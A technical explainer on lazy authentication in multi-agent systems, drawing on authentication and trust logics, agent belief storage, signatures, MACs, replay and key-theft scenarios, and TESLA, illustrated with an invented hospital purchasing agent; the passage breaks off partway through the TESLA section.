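# Lazy authentication in multi-agent systems: accepting a claim now and verifying its sender when the claim matters

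## What it means to accept a claim before checking who sent it

A computer program that uses lazy authentication stores what a message from another program claims without checking who sent it. It checks the sender only when the claim is about to affect a conclusion or an action. The more familiar method, eager authentication, checks every sender when the message arrives, before the program stores or uses anything. Both methods may use the same check, but they differ in how many checks the program runs and in what an impostor can do before being checked.

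An agent here is a program that receives messages, keeps some memory of them and acts, for instance by placing an order or writing to another agent. *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella, 2017) describes a multi-agent system as a number of agents plus an environment, each in some local state at any given time. An agent's local state contains all the information the agent has, including the keys it started with, the messages it has sent and received, and perhaps the reading of a clock. The model records the intended recipient when an agent sends a string of symbols, but it records only the string when an agent receives one, because the receiver may be unable to tell who sent it. The string may contain a sender's name, but that name is only a claim, since anyone who can write the rest of the message can also write the name.

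A hospital's purchasing agent might receive 10,000 messages a day from suppliers' agents about price changes, delivery dates and discontinued products, of which the hospital ends up using about 2%, or 200. (The figures are invented.) One morning, a message arrives in the name of a pump manufacturer, claiming that the manufacturer has withdrawn its P7 pump from sale. A claim is a statement that one agent receives from another. This one makes no difference that morning, because the hospital is not buying pumps. It matters when the agent is about to order some, perhaps a month later, because an agent that relies on the claim will send the order to another firm. An eager agent checks the sender of all 10,000 messages the day they arrive, while a lazy agent files the claim and checks its sender when the pump order comes up.

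### Authentic and true are different things

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) uses a model in which a guard examines every request for a file or device. The guard must identify the source of the request, which is authentication and answers the question "Who said this?" It must also interpret the access rule, which is authorisation and answers "Who is trusted to access this?" For a purchasing agent, authorisation covers more than access, because the agent also has to know which senders may settle which matters. The manufacturer may settle whether the P7 pump is on sale at all. A distributor may withdraw its own offer of the P7 but cannot take the pump off the market, even with a genuine message. Trust is separate from both authentication and authorisation, and is the receiver's judgement that a given sender is honest and competent on a given subject.

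Verifying who sent a claim does not establish that the claim is true. The manufacturer's agent could send an authentic notice that is false because the agent misread its own catalogue and the discontinued pump is actually P6. A rival firm that hears of the withdrawal early could also forge a notice from the manufacturer, hoping to sell the hospital its own pump, and what the notice says would be true.

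People tend to get the second case wrong. A failed check removes the agent's reason for relying on the claim, but the claim may still be true. An agent that discovered the forgery and concluded that P7 must still be on sale would order a pump that nobody sells.

### What "lazy" borrows from programming

A program that uses eager evaluation computes each expression as soon as it reaches it. With lazy evaluation, the program stores the instructions for computing the value and runs them only if a later step needs the result. If a program defines a list of a million square numbers and prints the third, a lazy language can compute that one square and never compute the others.

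*LazyAgent* (2026), which covers the execution of programs built from agents' tasks rather than identity checks, defines a policy as lazy if and only if it can leave a ready step unrun because the current goal does not need it. Starting with the steps that need the fewest resources does not count, and neither does reusing stored results, since an eager program can do both. By this test, a hospital agent that queues its messages all day and checks every sender overnight is still eager, because it performs all 10,000 checks. A lazy agent never performs the roughly 9,800 checks that no decision requires.

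The analogy with lazy evaluation fails in at least two ways. First, delaying an identity check can change its result, whereas an expression in a purely mathematical program has the same value whenever it is evaluated. Keys expire and owners revoke them, so a check that would have succeeded when the message arrived can fail a month later. Second, and more seriously, an unchecked message may already be affecting the system, while an unevaluated expression has no effect.

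Whether a system can safely accept a claim before checking it depends on how the claim can affect the rest of the system before the check. *Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict* (2012) gives an example, although the deferred check is of validity rather than identity. In Verdict, clients send anonymous messages by submitting ciphertexts with proofs that the ciphertexts are valid. An optimisation called "lazy proof verification" lets the servers process the ciphertexts without checking the proofs. The paper argues that this is secure with two of the three ways of constructing ciphertexts. With the third, which builds on the ElGamal encryption scheme, a malicious client can submit a ciphertext that cancels out those of other clients.

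### A phrase with no single source

"Lazy authentication" has no known founding paper. Engineers seem to have adopted the term independently for systems that could have required proof of identity at the start but required it later. Older uses may well exist, but an early dated case comes from a July 2001 email exchange about access rules for Squid, a web proxy. Francesco Chemolli wrote that "we want to be lazy in performing authentication" and do it only when needed. Nordstrom (2001), replying under the subject line *Re: external ACL*, corrected Chemolli's "needed for authentication" to refer to authorisation and called the behaviour "a very nice feature". He eventually wanted the proxy to demand authentication only after it had denied a request on rules that involved identity, though he saw security implications for existing configurations.

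The *LazySession* documentation for Shibboleth, a sign-on system for websites, calls a session "lazy" because it starts later in the user's dialogue with the application, or possibly never. A programmer's comment in Apache code likewise describes "Lazy Basic HTTP authentication", which forces a login only when the program needs the credentials.

Anthropic's *lazy authentication* uses the phrase for something close to this. It is a guide for developers of connectors, the add-ons through which the assistant Claude reaches outside services. With a connector that uses lazy authentication, a person can browse a shop's catalogue through Claude without signing in. When Claude calls a tool that needs the person's account, such as one that looks up their order history, the shop's server refuses the call and a sign-in prompt appears in the conversation. Claude repeats the call once the person has signed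 in.

Clients in related software can also authenticate eagerly or lazily. In ndk, a programming library for the Nostr messaging network, the *eagerAuth property* determines whether the client proves its identity as soon as a server issues a challenge or waits until the server requires authentication. A 2026 draft proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and the client programs that use them, describes a similar inconsistency among agents. Some validate their own credentials early, while others do so only at the first call to a language model, and users then run into errors in the middle of their work.

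These systems delay presenting or testing a party's own credentials. If the credentials turn out to be missing, the request is usually refused and a login prompt appears. Anthropic tells developers to leave open, before sign-in, only the tools that are safe without an identity, so nothing important has depended on an unverified identity. From here on, lazy authentication means that the receiver of a claim delays checking who sent it. The hospital's agent has already stored the pump notice in its memory, so if the sender turns out to be an impostor, there is something to undo. Squid's developers came a little closer to this, since the party receiving the request decides when to check, but they were deciding whether to let a request through and had no stored claims to deal with.

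*Verify-on-Demand* (Weimerskirch and Krishnan, 2011) describes the closest published practice, for cars that repeatedly broadcast safety messages to one another. The normal design verifies the signature on every message received and processes only those that pass. Weimerskirch and Krishnan observe that most routine messages never lead to a driver warning or a control action, because a system that warned too often would be a nuisance. They therefore process the messages first and authenticate on demand. The hospital's situation is nearly the same, except that a car's report of its current position goes out of date almost at once, while the pump notice may sit in memory for a month.

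### "Says" and "speaks for"

Lampson and colleagues also supply a notation that shows exactly what a lazy agent has and what it has put off obtaining. They call any source of statements a principal. Principals include people, machines, roles, groups, and channels such as network connections or encryption keys. Only a channel can make a statement to a computer directly, so a person has to go through one.

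They write *A says s* when principal A makes the statement s. The intuitive meaning, they explain, is a little weaker than that A uttered s, since A may be absent and may never have seen s; it is that one may proceed as though A had uttered it. In the conference version of 1991, Lampson and colleagues also put this as A being responsible for s. The companion notion is *A speaks for B*, written A ⇒ B: if A says something, one may take B to say the same thing. As a rule of inference:

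> from A ⇒ B and *A says s*, conclude *B says s*.

Let M be the pump manufacturer, K a key, and p the claim that M has withdrawn P7. If the message carries a valid digital signature made with K, the agent can conclude *K says p*. This is of little use until the agent knows whose key K is. Given K ⇒ M, the agent can conclude *M says p*, which completes the authentication.

The premise K ⇒ M comes from M. Under the handoff rule, if A′ speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. Suppose the hospital has known for years that a long-term key L speaks for the manufacturer, and L says that the newer key K also speaks for the manufacturer. The rule then yields K ⇒ M. Each premise in such a chain has a lifetime, and the conclusion lasts only as long as the shortest-lived premise. An agent that waits a month to work through the chain may find that a premise has expired.

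The chain does not establish p, because the theory does not allow anyone to infer p from *M says p*. The one exception is a statement by M that some other principal speaks for M, which an agent may believe because M has the right to appoint its own spokesmen. Whether M also has the right to settle the facts about pump sales is a matter of authorisation, and the agent has to supply that premise itself.

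Before checking the signature, the agent cannot even conclude *K says p*. An unchecked claim fits the notation's quoting form well: *C | M says p* means that C says that M says p. M need not have said it, since C, in the paper's words, "could be mistaken or lying". Here, a network channel C has delivered a text with the manufacturer's name on it, and the lazy agent stores it as a quotation. Authentication means getting from this quotation to *M says p* by testing the signature and then finding grounds for K ⇒ M.

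### Three questions about a message

Lampson and colleagues treat lifetimes informally and say explicitly that timeliness plays no part in their formal system. This is a gap for an agent that holds claims for weeks. An older system, now known as BAN logic, covers part of it. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990) set it out in *A Logic of Authentication*, and it takes its name from their initials. The logic tracks what each party to an exchange is entitled to believe, and it requires a received message to pass three tests before the receiver may believe its content. In the rules below, H is the hospital's agent.

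1. *Who sent it?* If H believes that K is M's public key, and H sees the claim signed with the matching secret key, then H may believe that M once said it.
2. *Is it fresh?* If H also believes that the claim is recent, meaning that nobody sent it in any message before the current exchange began, then H may believe that M believes it now.
3. *Is the sender an authority on it?* If H also believes that M "controls" the claim, in the sense of having jurisdiction over the subject, then H may believe the claim itself.

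A message can fail at any one of these. The rival's forgery fails at the first. The manufacturer withdrew P7 over a fault two years ago and later brought it back. If somebody recorded the genuine withdrawal notice and sends it again now, it passes the first and fails the second. The distributor's notice passes both and fails the third.

Professionals missed the second failure, which is accepting an old message as a current one. In the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a server gives two parties a shared secret key, and one of them forwards it to the other in a message the server has encrypted. *Logics of authentication* (Coulouris, Dollimore and Kindberg, 1994) describes Burrows and colleagues' analysis of the protocol. The party who receives the forwarded message can establish that the server once vouched for the key, but not when, so the message may be a replay from an earlier run. The protocol's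 security depended on an unstated assumption that the key was fresh.

Deferring verification makes it harder to establish that a claim was fresh when it arrived. BAN logic divides time into the present, which begins with the current exchange, and the past before it. The pump notice may have been fresh on arrival, but by the time of the order it belongs to the past. The agent can still check the signature to confirm that M said it, but can't establish that the notice was new that morning unless it kept some evidence of that. Checking the signature on arrival wouldn't help the agent determine whether the manufacturer still stands by its statement a month later, because the stored claim would be just as old.

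BAN logic has limits that matter for a purchasing agent. Burrows and colleagues analyse the beliefs of trustworthy parties and do not try to cover the authentication of untrustworthy ones. The step from "M said it" to "M believes it" assumes that M is honest, so a supplier that lies under its own name and key still passes the first two questions. The hospital has to judge separately whether to trust the supplier. Coulouris and colleagues warn that somebody must first translate real messages into logical formulas, and that the analysis is only as good as the translation. Halpern and colleagues call many of the criticisms of BAN logic legitimate, but they think later methods lost its valuable ability to express what designers mean by belief, trust, freshness and jurisdiction.

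Coulouris and colleagues also stress that BAN logic distinguishes seeing a statement from believing it. An agent sees a statement when it receives a message containing it and can read and repeat it. It believes the statement only when the rules or its starting assumptions entitle it to. From the morning the notice arrives until the pump order, the lazy agent sees the statement that P7 is off the market but is not yet entitled to believe it. BAN logic has no state between the two, but the reconstruction by Halpern and colleagues does. They treat belief as knowledge that a statement has at least a certain probability, so an agent can assign an unchecked claim some probability below that threshold.

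## How an agent stores a claim without yet believing it

An agent needs to store a claim in a form that separates what it has received from what it still has to establish. A probability alone doesn't record that difference. Suppose the hospital's agent writes down only that the P7 pump is off the market with probability 0.7. A month later, it can't tell from that number that the doubt is about who sent a notice, or which notice it was, so it doesn't know which check would settle the matter.

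One rule connects the two. Let m be a message, j its claimed sender and p the claim in it:

> from *received(m, j, p)* and *authentic(m, j)* and *trusted(j, p)*, conclude *p*.

The agent can establish *received(m, j, p)* by reading the message, since it means only that m arrived with j's name on it and p in it. An identity check establishes *authentic(m, j)*, and *trusted(j, p)* means that the agent trusts j on the subject of p. The hospital has bought pumps from the manufacturer, M, for years and trusts it to know its own catalogue. When the notice arrives, the agent therefore has *received* and *trusted*, and the lazy method leaves *authentic(m, M)* unverified for now.

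Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *Arguing about Trust in Information Sources*, divide the trust condition into sincerity and competence. Trusting a source's sincerity means believing that if it tells you p, it believes p. Trusting its competence means believing that if it believes p, p is true. Trusting both means believing that if the source tells you p, p is true, which Amgoud and Demolombe call trust in validity. A supplier fails the sincerity condition if it lies and the competence condition if it misreads its own catalogue.

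The linking rule doesn't guarantee that p is true, because even an honest and competent manufacturer makes mistakes. "Conclude p" therefore means that the agent may believe p until it has reason not to. The rule also doesn't cover freshness or authorisation, which the agent has to check separately.

### Three ways to file the pump notice

The simplest way is to add the claim to the agent's beliefs with a tag that names its source. Jason, a programming language for agents, does this by default. When agent a receives a "tell" message containing `v(10)` from agent b, it adds `v(10)[source(b)]` to its beliefs. The part in square brackets, called an annotation, is `source(percept)` for anything the agent sensed and `source(self)` for notes it made for its own use. JaKtA, another agent language, distinguishes the same three origins.

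The agent stores the pump notice as `withdrawn(p7)[source(maker)]`. In Jason, a query matches a belief if the query's annotations are a subset of the belief's, so a plan's query for `withdrawn(p7)` alone succeeds, and the hospital orders from another firm based on an unchecked message. The programmer could have the agent add the annotation `checked` after a successful check and write the ordering plan to query `withdrawn(p7)[checked]`, which fails until then. But Jason leaves every annotation except the source to the programmer, so this protection works only if every plan that relies on the claim includes `checked` in its query.

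The agent can also lose the source tag during reasoning. Suppose it has a rule that a withdrawn pump is unavailable, written `unavailable(X) :- withdrawn(X)`. A query for `unavailable(p7)` succeeds, but a query for `unavailable(p7)[source(maker)]` fails, because the conclusion does not inherit the tag of the belief it was derived from. The programmer has to write each rule so that it copies the source to the conclusion.

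Two of Jason's message types make tagged beliefs even riskier. An agent sends "askOne" to ask whether the receiver believes something, and if it does, Jason normally replies automatically with a "tell". A second hospital that asked about the P7 would receive the unchecked claim and record the first hospital as its source. An agent sends "untell" to make the receiver remove a belief that the sender supplied earlier. An impostor who could send "untell" in the manufacturer's name could make the agent delete a genuine notice, so an "untell" needs an identity check at least as much as a claim does.

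A lecture on Jason from Mines Saint-Étienne includes a plan in which the agent reacts to a report from A only if it believes that A is sincere. This guard checks whether A is *trusted* but not whether the report is *authentic*, so an agent that believes A is sincere would also react to a report forged in A's name.

Storing the claim as a quotation is more cautious, because the agent then believes only that message 417 arrived in M's name and claimed that M has withdrawn the P7. It can infer that somebody wants the hospital to believe this, or that the message conflicts with a distributor's price list that still offers the pump. It can also ask M directly. It cannot infer that the P7 is off the market, or even that M made the claim.

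An agent can overlook a claim stored as a quotation. If the ordering plan looks for `withdrawn(p7)` only among the agent's beliefs, it finds nothing, and the hospital orders a P7 as if no notice had come. The plan has to search the quotations as well. Jason can support storing claims as quotations because it also has a message type, "signal", that gives the receiver an event to react to. According to the release notes for Jason's *version 3.3* (2024), a signal adds no belief, unlike "tell". A plan that handles the event could then write the quotation. The hospital can't count on suppliers to choose "signal", but programmers can also redefine what "tell" does on arrival.

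The remaining option is to store the conditional belief that p is true if message 417 is authentic and M is reliable on p. An agent planning a pump order can infer from this that it should buy from another firm if the notice is genuine, and see that its choice of firm depends on one identity check. If it were ordering tubing that fits both the P7 and its rivals, it would reach the same decision whether or not the notice was genuine, so it could skip the check. A tagged belief doesn't help the agent judge whether the check matters, because the agent proceeds as though p were true.

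A quotation and the linking rule together imply the conditional belief, because given *received(417, M, p)*, p follows from the rule if the other two conditions hold. The conditional belief does not imply the quotation, since an agent may believe that M's notice would be reliable if it were authentic without any notice having arrived. It therefore seems best to store the quotation and derive the conditional belief when a decision comes up. If the check then fails, neither becomes false, because the message did arrive in M's name and the conditional yields p only if its condition holds. With a tagged belief, the agent has to remove p and find whatever it derived from p.

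### Reasoning backwards from the claim

A conditional belief also lets an agent treat evidence against a claim as evidence that the message was forged, even before checking its signature. Suppose a nurse sees a new P7 for sale in the manufacturer's own showroom. If M is reliable about its catalogue, then M did not send the notice.

Amgoud and Demolombe's system makes this inference, but one of their examples shows why it is unreliable. An agent starts with four candidate beliefs that cannot all be true: j told it p, j is sincere about p, whatever j tells it about p is true, and p is false. The system finds coherent sets of arguments that defeat every argument outside them, which gives three possible outcomes here. The agent can accept p. It can keep its trust in j and deny that j told it p. Or it can accept that j told it p and sincerely believed it, but conclude that j was wrong. The system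 accepts only what all three outcomes support, so it leaves undecided both whether p is true and whether j sent the message.

An identity check would partly resolve this deadlock. If the check shows that message 417 is authentic, the agent can no longer deny that M sent it and has to choose between its trust in M and the nurse's report. If the check fails, the conflict disappears, because M never contradicted the nurse.

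An agent can also treat a source's silence as evidence. Amgoud and Demolombe define trust in completeness as the belief that if p were true, the source would have told you. A hospital that relies on M to announce every withdrawal may infer from M's silence that the P7 is still on sale. While the notice is unchecked, the agent cannot make that inference because it does not know whether M has been silent. If the notice turns out to be a forgery and M has sent nothing else, the agent may again infer that the pump is on sale. This inference rests on M's silence, not on the forgery, and is only as reliable as M is prompt in announcing withdrawals.

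### What the logics of trust take for granted

Logicians have worked out the step from being told something to believing it in some detail. C.-J. Liau published the logic that many of them build on in 2003. It has separate operators for belief, for being informed and for trust, and its central axiom, for a receiver i and a source j, is:

> B<sub>i</sub> I<sub>ij</sub> p ∧ T<sub>ij</sub> p → B<sub>i</sub> p

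Under Liau's axiom, if agent i believes that j has informed it of p, and i trusts j's judgement on p, then i believes p. This trust is the *trusted* condition of the linking rule. The belief that j informed i covers the other two conditions, receipt and authenticity. Authentication could support this belief, but the axiom takes it as given and does not explain how i could justify it.

*From Signed Information to Belief in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Perrussel, Lorini and Thévenin, describes the closest thing to a quotation store. It writes *Sign(b, p)* when p is true according to source b, and an agent can believe *Sign(b, p)* without believing p. "Signed" here means attributed, not cryptographically signed. In the paper's example, a detective interviews two witnesses to a collision between a blue, a red and a yellow car. The first blames the blue car, the second blames the red, and both say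 the yellow car was not at fault. The detective believes that both witnesses signed what they told him, but if he has no reason to prefer either, he adopts only what they agree on. If he ranks the first witness as more reliable, he also concludes that the blue car caused the accident. In general, the agent starts with the most reliable sources and works down, adopting whatever is consistent with what it has already accepted.

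The ranking makes it more useful to forge a highly ranked sender's name. Suppose that a distributor truthfully tells the hospital that M still sells the P7, while someone sends a forged notice in M's name saying that M no longer does. The hospital ranks M above the distributor on M's own products, so it believes the forgery and rejects the true statement.

Perrussel and colleagues assume that the receiver is certain who is speaking. They prove that after a tells b that p, b believes *Sign(a, p)*. Before the hospital checks the sender, it knows only that a network channel attributes p to M. Their language cannot express this directly as a signed statement, because signed statements are restricted to plain facts such as "the blue car caused the accident", and "M signed p" is not one.

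A forgery can make the beliefs of an agent of this kind inconsistent as well as false. Perrussel and colleagues also assume that no source contradicts itself, and they acknowledge as a drawback that an update can leave the receiver with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose M tells the hospital that the P7 is on sale, and the hospital then receives a forged notice in M's name saying that it is not. The agent must believe that M signed both statements and that M never contradicts itself, so no possible situation fits its beliefs. In this logic, an agent with no possible situations left believes everything. An agent that stores quotations avoids this because it only records two messages with M's name on them.

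*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) gives an example of how belief in a report can depend on the name attached to it. A patient believes that she is healthy and that the diamond in her necklace is real. If a doctor reports that she is sick and a jeweller reports that the diamond is fake, she comes to believe both reports, but if the names are swapped, she believes neither.

*Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) develops a model in which the receiver may accept only part of a report. For each source, the receiver sorts the possible situations into groups. It trusts the source to tell one group from another, but not to tell apart the situations within a group. If a report fits any situation in a group, the receiver treats it as fitting the whole group. The receiver then adopts the most plausible of all the situations included this way.

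Suppose a distributor's message, which the hospital has already authenticated, claims that the distributor no longer offers the P7 and that M has withdrawn it altogether. The hospital trusts the distributor about its own offer but not about M's plans. There are four possible situations:

| | M still sells the P7 | M has withdrawn the P7 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor offers it | situation 1 | situation 2 |
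| Distributor does not offer it | situation 3 | situation 4 |

The message describes situation 4. The hospital does not trust the distributor to distinguish situation 3 from situation 4, so it takes the report to mean only that one of the two holds. If it finds situation 3 more plausible, because it had no other reason to think that M had stopped selling the P7, it comes to believe that the distributor's offer has ended and that M still sells the pump.

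The result depends on that prior ranking as well as on trust. Hunter's 2014 example treats every situation that conflicts with the patient's starting beliefs as equally implausible. On that ranking, the doctor's report of an illness should leave her with no opinion about whether the diamond is real, but Hunter mistakenly lists her as still believing that it is. Booth and Hunter's later version uses a finer ranking, under which she keeps that belief.

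Booth and Hunter explicitly assume that every piece of new information carries the name of the agent that reported it. A designer could handle unchecked senders by not trusting them to tell any situations apart, which puts all situations in a single group. Booth and Hunter prove that a report from such a source changes no beliefs. This is safe, but the report leaves no trace to check later, so the agent would still need to store quoted reports separately.

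*Trust-based belief change* (Lorini, Jiang and Perrussel) extends Liau's logic into DL-BT, adding degrees of trust and belief and an operator for the effects of an announcement. This operator specifies the speaker, whom earlier logics of public announcements left out. If the receiver does not trust the speaker on the subject, the announcement changes none of the receiver's beliefs about the facts. DL-BT cannot express an announcement that one agent makes in another's name, so it too assumes that the receiver knows who the speaker is.

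DL-BT allows more than one policy for combining reports. In an example from Lorini and colleagues, Bill is undecided about whether a stock will rise. On a scale from 0 to 5, he trusts Mary's judgement at 3 and Jack's at 1. Under the additive policy, if both say the stock will rise, Bill believes it at strength 4. If they disagree, he sides with whichever trusted source spoke last, even if that is Jack. Under the compensatory policy, opposing reports offset each other, so if Mary predicts a rise and Jack denies it, Bill believes in the rise at strength 3 − 1 = 2.

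The additive policy has two problems when identity checks come late. First, it counts repetition as support. A second announcement from Mary would raise Bill's belief from 3 to the maximum of 5, and so would a replayed recording of her first. Second, Bill's final belief depends on the order in which he processes the same messages. Suppose Mary predicts a fall and Jack then predicts a rise. Bill ends up agreeing with Jack if he processes the messages as they arrive, but with Mary if he checks Jack's message first and Mary's a week later, updating his beliefs after each check.

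A lazy agent can still use any of these logics. It should store each claim as a quotation until a check succeeds, and only then add the claim to the logic under the sender's verified name. It also has to remember which messages it has already counted and when each one arrived.

### What to record with the claim

For that, the agent needs a provenance record for each claim. The fields below follow from the problems described so far, and the example entries for the pump notice are invented.

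| Field | Entry for the pump notice | Why the agent needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | 417 | To avoid counting a second copy as new support |
| Claim | The notice's exact wording | To avoid checking or acting on a paraphrase |
| Claimed sender | M | To know whose identity to check |
| Route | Supplier network, no intermediary | To ask whoever passed the claim on where it came from |
| Times | Dated 2 March, arrived 3 March | To handle claims in the right order and judge whether they are out of date |
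| Result of check | Not yet checked | To keep the claim out of the agent's beliefs |
| Evidence of origin | Link to the saved message and signature | To make a later check possible |
| Other sources | None | To know whether the claim can stand without this message |
| Uses | None | To find the conclusions that depend on the claim |

The agent needs more values than yes and no to record the result of a check. A failed signature is a reason for suspicion, whereas a check that the agent could not complete, perhaps because a server was down, is a reason to try again. If a check succeeds, the agent should also record whose identity it established, because a notice with M's name on it may turn out to come from M's distributor, which the hospital trusts on fewer subjects.

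The route a claim took matters when agents repeat what others have told them, because checking b's identity would prove only that b repeated the claim. Perrussel and colleagues point out that an agent receiving a claim from b can ask b for its source and then question that source. If b's records are good, the hospital can trace a rumour about the P7 to whoever started it.

The table omits trust because it can change between a claim's arrival and its use, so the agent should reassess it when the claim matters. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) describes a tool that bases trust in a source on the accuracy of its past reports. An agent that scores suppliers this way should count only authenticated reports. Otherwise, anyone could ruin the hospital's trust in M by sending false notices in M's name.

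Designers are most likely to leave out the list of uses, because the agent has to update it every time it draws a conclusion. This bookkeeping is usually called truth maintenance. The list of other sources takes less work to maintain, and Jason already keeps one. The Mines Saint-Étienne lecture shows an agent, Tom, who believes that Alice is a liar, with both himself and Bob as sources. If Bob's message proved to be a forgery, Tom could remove Bob from the annotation and keep the belief with himself as its source.

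An agent that merges p into its beliefs without keeping a record of the claim can't verify the sender later. Its belief that the P7 is off the market looks the same as its belief that the hospital has 400 beds. When a pump order comes up, the agent has no reason to check the claim and no record of which sender to check. Suppose M announces in May that someone stole its signing key in February. An agent with records can list every claim that has arrived in M's name since February and recheck each one, but an agent without them can't tell which of its beliefs the thief might have supplied.

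## Evidence of identity that can still be checked later

After a key theft like the one M announced in May, the hospital's agent can't tell M's notices from the thief's by rechecking the signatures, because both have valid signatures from the same key. The agent's ability to establish who sent a message then depends on the evidence of origin that came with it and on what the agent recorded when it arrived.

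### Which evidence survives storage

A digital signature is the best kind of evidence to store for checking later. M computes it from the message with a private key that only M holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*, note that a receiver who has only the public key cannot sign a new message. A later check therefore needs only the message, the signature, the public key and the certificate that ties the key to M, and M doesn't have to be online.

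Ruess and Shankar (2023), in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic*, use a visa as an example of evidence that can be checked later. If a consulate signs a statement that John Doe may enter the country for 90 days, a border officer can check it with the consulate's public key, without asking anyone whether the consulate issued it. Anybody can make up an unsigned statement, so the officer would have to query the authorities' database. Even with a signed visa, the officer's rules may still require a check that nobody has revoked it recently.

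A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. In *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP*, Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer (2004) explain that a matching MAC proves to the receiver, Bob, that Alice wrote the message, because only the two of them know the key and he knows he didn't write it. They also explain that Bob can't prove this to anyone else. "Anyone who can verify can also forge", as Goldberg (2007) put it in seminar slides, so Bob could have computed the same MAC himself.

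The hospital's agent can check a MAC a month later if it has kept the key and nobody else has obtained it. If the agent shares the key with the hospital's stock-control program, either program could have written the notice. An intruder who reads the agent's memory gets the key and can add forged messages that pass the check. With signatures, the intruder would find only M's public key, which can't be used to forge messages.

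Off-the-Record Messaging, a chat protocol designed by Borisov and colleagues, deliberately makes its MACs useless as later evidence of who wrote a message. Once Alice knows that Bob has received every message she authenticated with a certain key, she publishes that key so that anyone can forge messages with it. Borisov and colleagues argue that Bob no longer needs the key because he has already checked those messages, but he might not have if he verifies lazily. When Bob's replies use newer keys, Alice infers that he has received her messages, but this doesn't prove that he checked every one. Signal's *Simplifying OTR deniability* describes a later design that doesn't need to publish old keys, because anyone can already forge a whole conversation using only a person's public key.

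In a challenge and response, the receiver sends a fresh random number, and the other party returns it signed or with a MAC. This shows that someone with M's key is answering now. It works a month later only if M is still reachable, and even then it doesn't show who wrote message 417. For that, the agent has to include the notice in the challenge and ask M to sign a statement that it sent that exact text. M can then also say whether it still stands by the notice, which no stored evidence can establish.

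TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, authenticates a connection. The programs at the two ends normally discard their shared keys after the connection closes, and the agent receives plain text with no proof of who sent it. A month later, the agent can't distinguish that text from something an impostor typed. It can only record whose connection delivered the message when it arrives, and by then the identity check has already happened. Perrig and colleagues warn that an application is vulnerable if it assumes that a separate verifier has checked everything it receives, because some packets may have bypassed the verifier. The agent should therefore treat a message as unchecked unless the connection software has explicitly recorded a successful check.

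### What goes wrong during the wait

Suppose the certificate that ties key K to M expires on 31 March, and the agent checks the notice on 3 April. The signature still matches, but the certificate has expired. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes an experimental system that accepts a proof of identity only while every certificate in it is valid. That makes sense for a request to open a file now. But to find out who sent a notice on 3 March, the agent needs to know whether the certificate was valid that day, so it must have kept the certificate and know when the notice arrived.

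The date written in the notice doesn't prove when the notice arrived. A thief who steals K on 10 March can sign a notice on 12 March and date it 1 March, and the signature will be valid. If M then revokes K, the agent learns that it can no longer rely on K, but it can't tell from the signature alone whether M or the thief signed the notice.

An attacker can replay an old message, such as M's withdrawal notice from two years ago, without stealing a key. If the signed text includes a date, the agent can see that the notice is old. Otherwise, it can detect the replay only if it received the original and still has a record of it.

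An agent that plans to check senders later therefore has to do three things when a message arrives:

1. *Record the time of receipt* from its own clock, before the message waits in any queue.
2. *Check for repeats* by comparing the message with those it has already received.
3. *Keep the original bytes*, along with any signature and certificates. A signature covers exact bytes, so it won't match a summary or a reformatted copy.

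None of these steps requires M's key or any contact with M. When the agent looks for repeats among messages it hasn't yet authenticated, it should compare whole messages, not just their identifiers. If a forger sends a message numbered 417 before M's own message 417 arrives, an agent that compares only the numbers will keep the forgery and discard the genuine notice. The agent also has to protect its record of receipt times, since anyone who can edit it can backdate a forgery.

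### A key stolen between receipt and check

Here is an invented example in which a thief obtains M's key after the pump notice arrives but before the agent checks it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Message 417 arrives, dated 2 March. M sent it to withdraw the P7. |
| 10 March | A thief copies M's key K. |
| 12 March | Message 602 arrives, dated 1 March. The thief sent it in M's name to withdraw the P8. |
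| 20 March | M discovers the theft, revokes K and announces that the thief took it on 10 March. |
| 3 April | The hospital is about to order pumps, and its agent checks both messages. |

Both signatures match, so if the agent ignores the revocation, it accepts the forgery. If it rejects everything signed with a revoked key, it also rejects M's genuine notice. Going by the dates in the messages would be worse, because the forgery has the earlier date.

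The agent can use the receipt times to tell which signatures still count as evidence. Message 417 was in its memory a week before K was stolen, so the thief couldn't have signed it. Message 602 arrived after the theft, so its signature no longer shows that M sent it. The agent also has to authenticate M's announcement of the theft. It can't rely on K for this, because the thief could use K to announce a false date, but M can sign the announcement with L, the long-term key that the hospital has known for years.

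If M knows only that K was safe on 1 March and that the thief had it by 20 March, message 417 is also in doubt, and the agent should ask M to confirm it. The receipt record is also less useful to outsiders, because a second hospital has no particular reason to trust the first hospital's clock. Heaton observes in *Off-The-Record Messaging part 4* that signatures are weaker proof if people suspect that someone stole the private key. An independent service could help by signing a fingerprint of the notice and the time on 3 March.

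Borisov and colleagues point out that the theft of a key doesn't invalidate a signature Bob verified a week earlier. An eager agent that checked message 417 on arrival could therefore keep relying on it. But it would also have accepted the forged message 602 on 12 March, eight days before M revoked the key, and would have to find and recheck it later. The lazy agent catches the forgery at its first check because M has announced the theft by then. So waiting can make an identity check more accurate, as long as the agent recorded when each message arrived.

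### TESLA, where the key comes after the message

TESLA uses a short delay to authenticate broadcasts to many receivers who don't trust one another. The receivers can't all share one MAC key with the sender, because any of them could then forge messages to the others. The sender could sign every message instead, but Perrig and colleagues say the cryptography behind MACs is 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more efficient than signatures. TESLA uses MACs and keeps each key secret until after the receivers should have the message.

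The sender divides time into intervals and assigns a key to each. It picks the last key, K<sub>N</sub>, at random and computes the others backwards with a function F that nobody can feasibly reverse:

> K<sub>i</sub> = F(K<sub>i+1</sub>)

Anyone who has one key can compute all the earlier keys but none of the later ones. Each receiver starts with an authenticated copy of the first key, K<sub>0</sub>, which the sender typically signs. A packet sent in interval i contains the message, the number i, a MAC made with a key derived from K<sub>i</sub>, and the older key K<sub>i−d</sub>, where d is the number of intervals the sender waits before disclosing a key.

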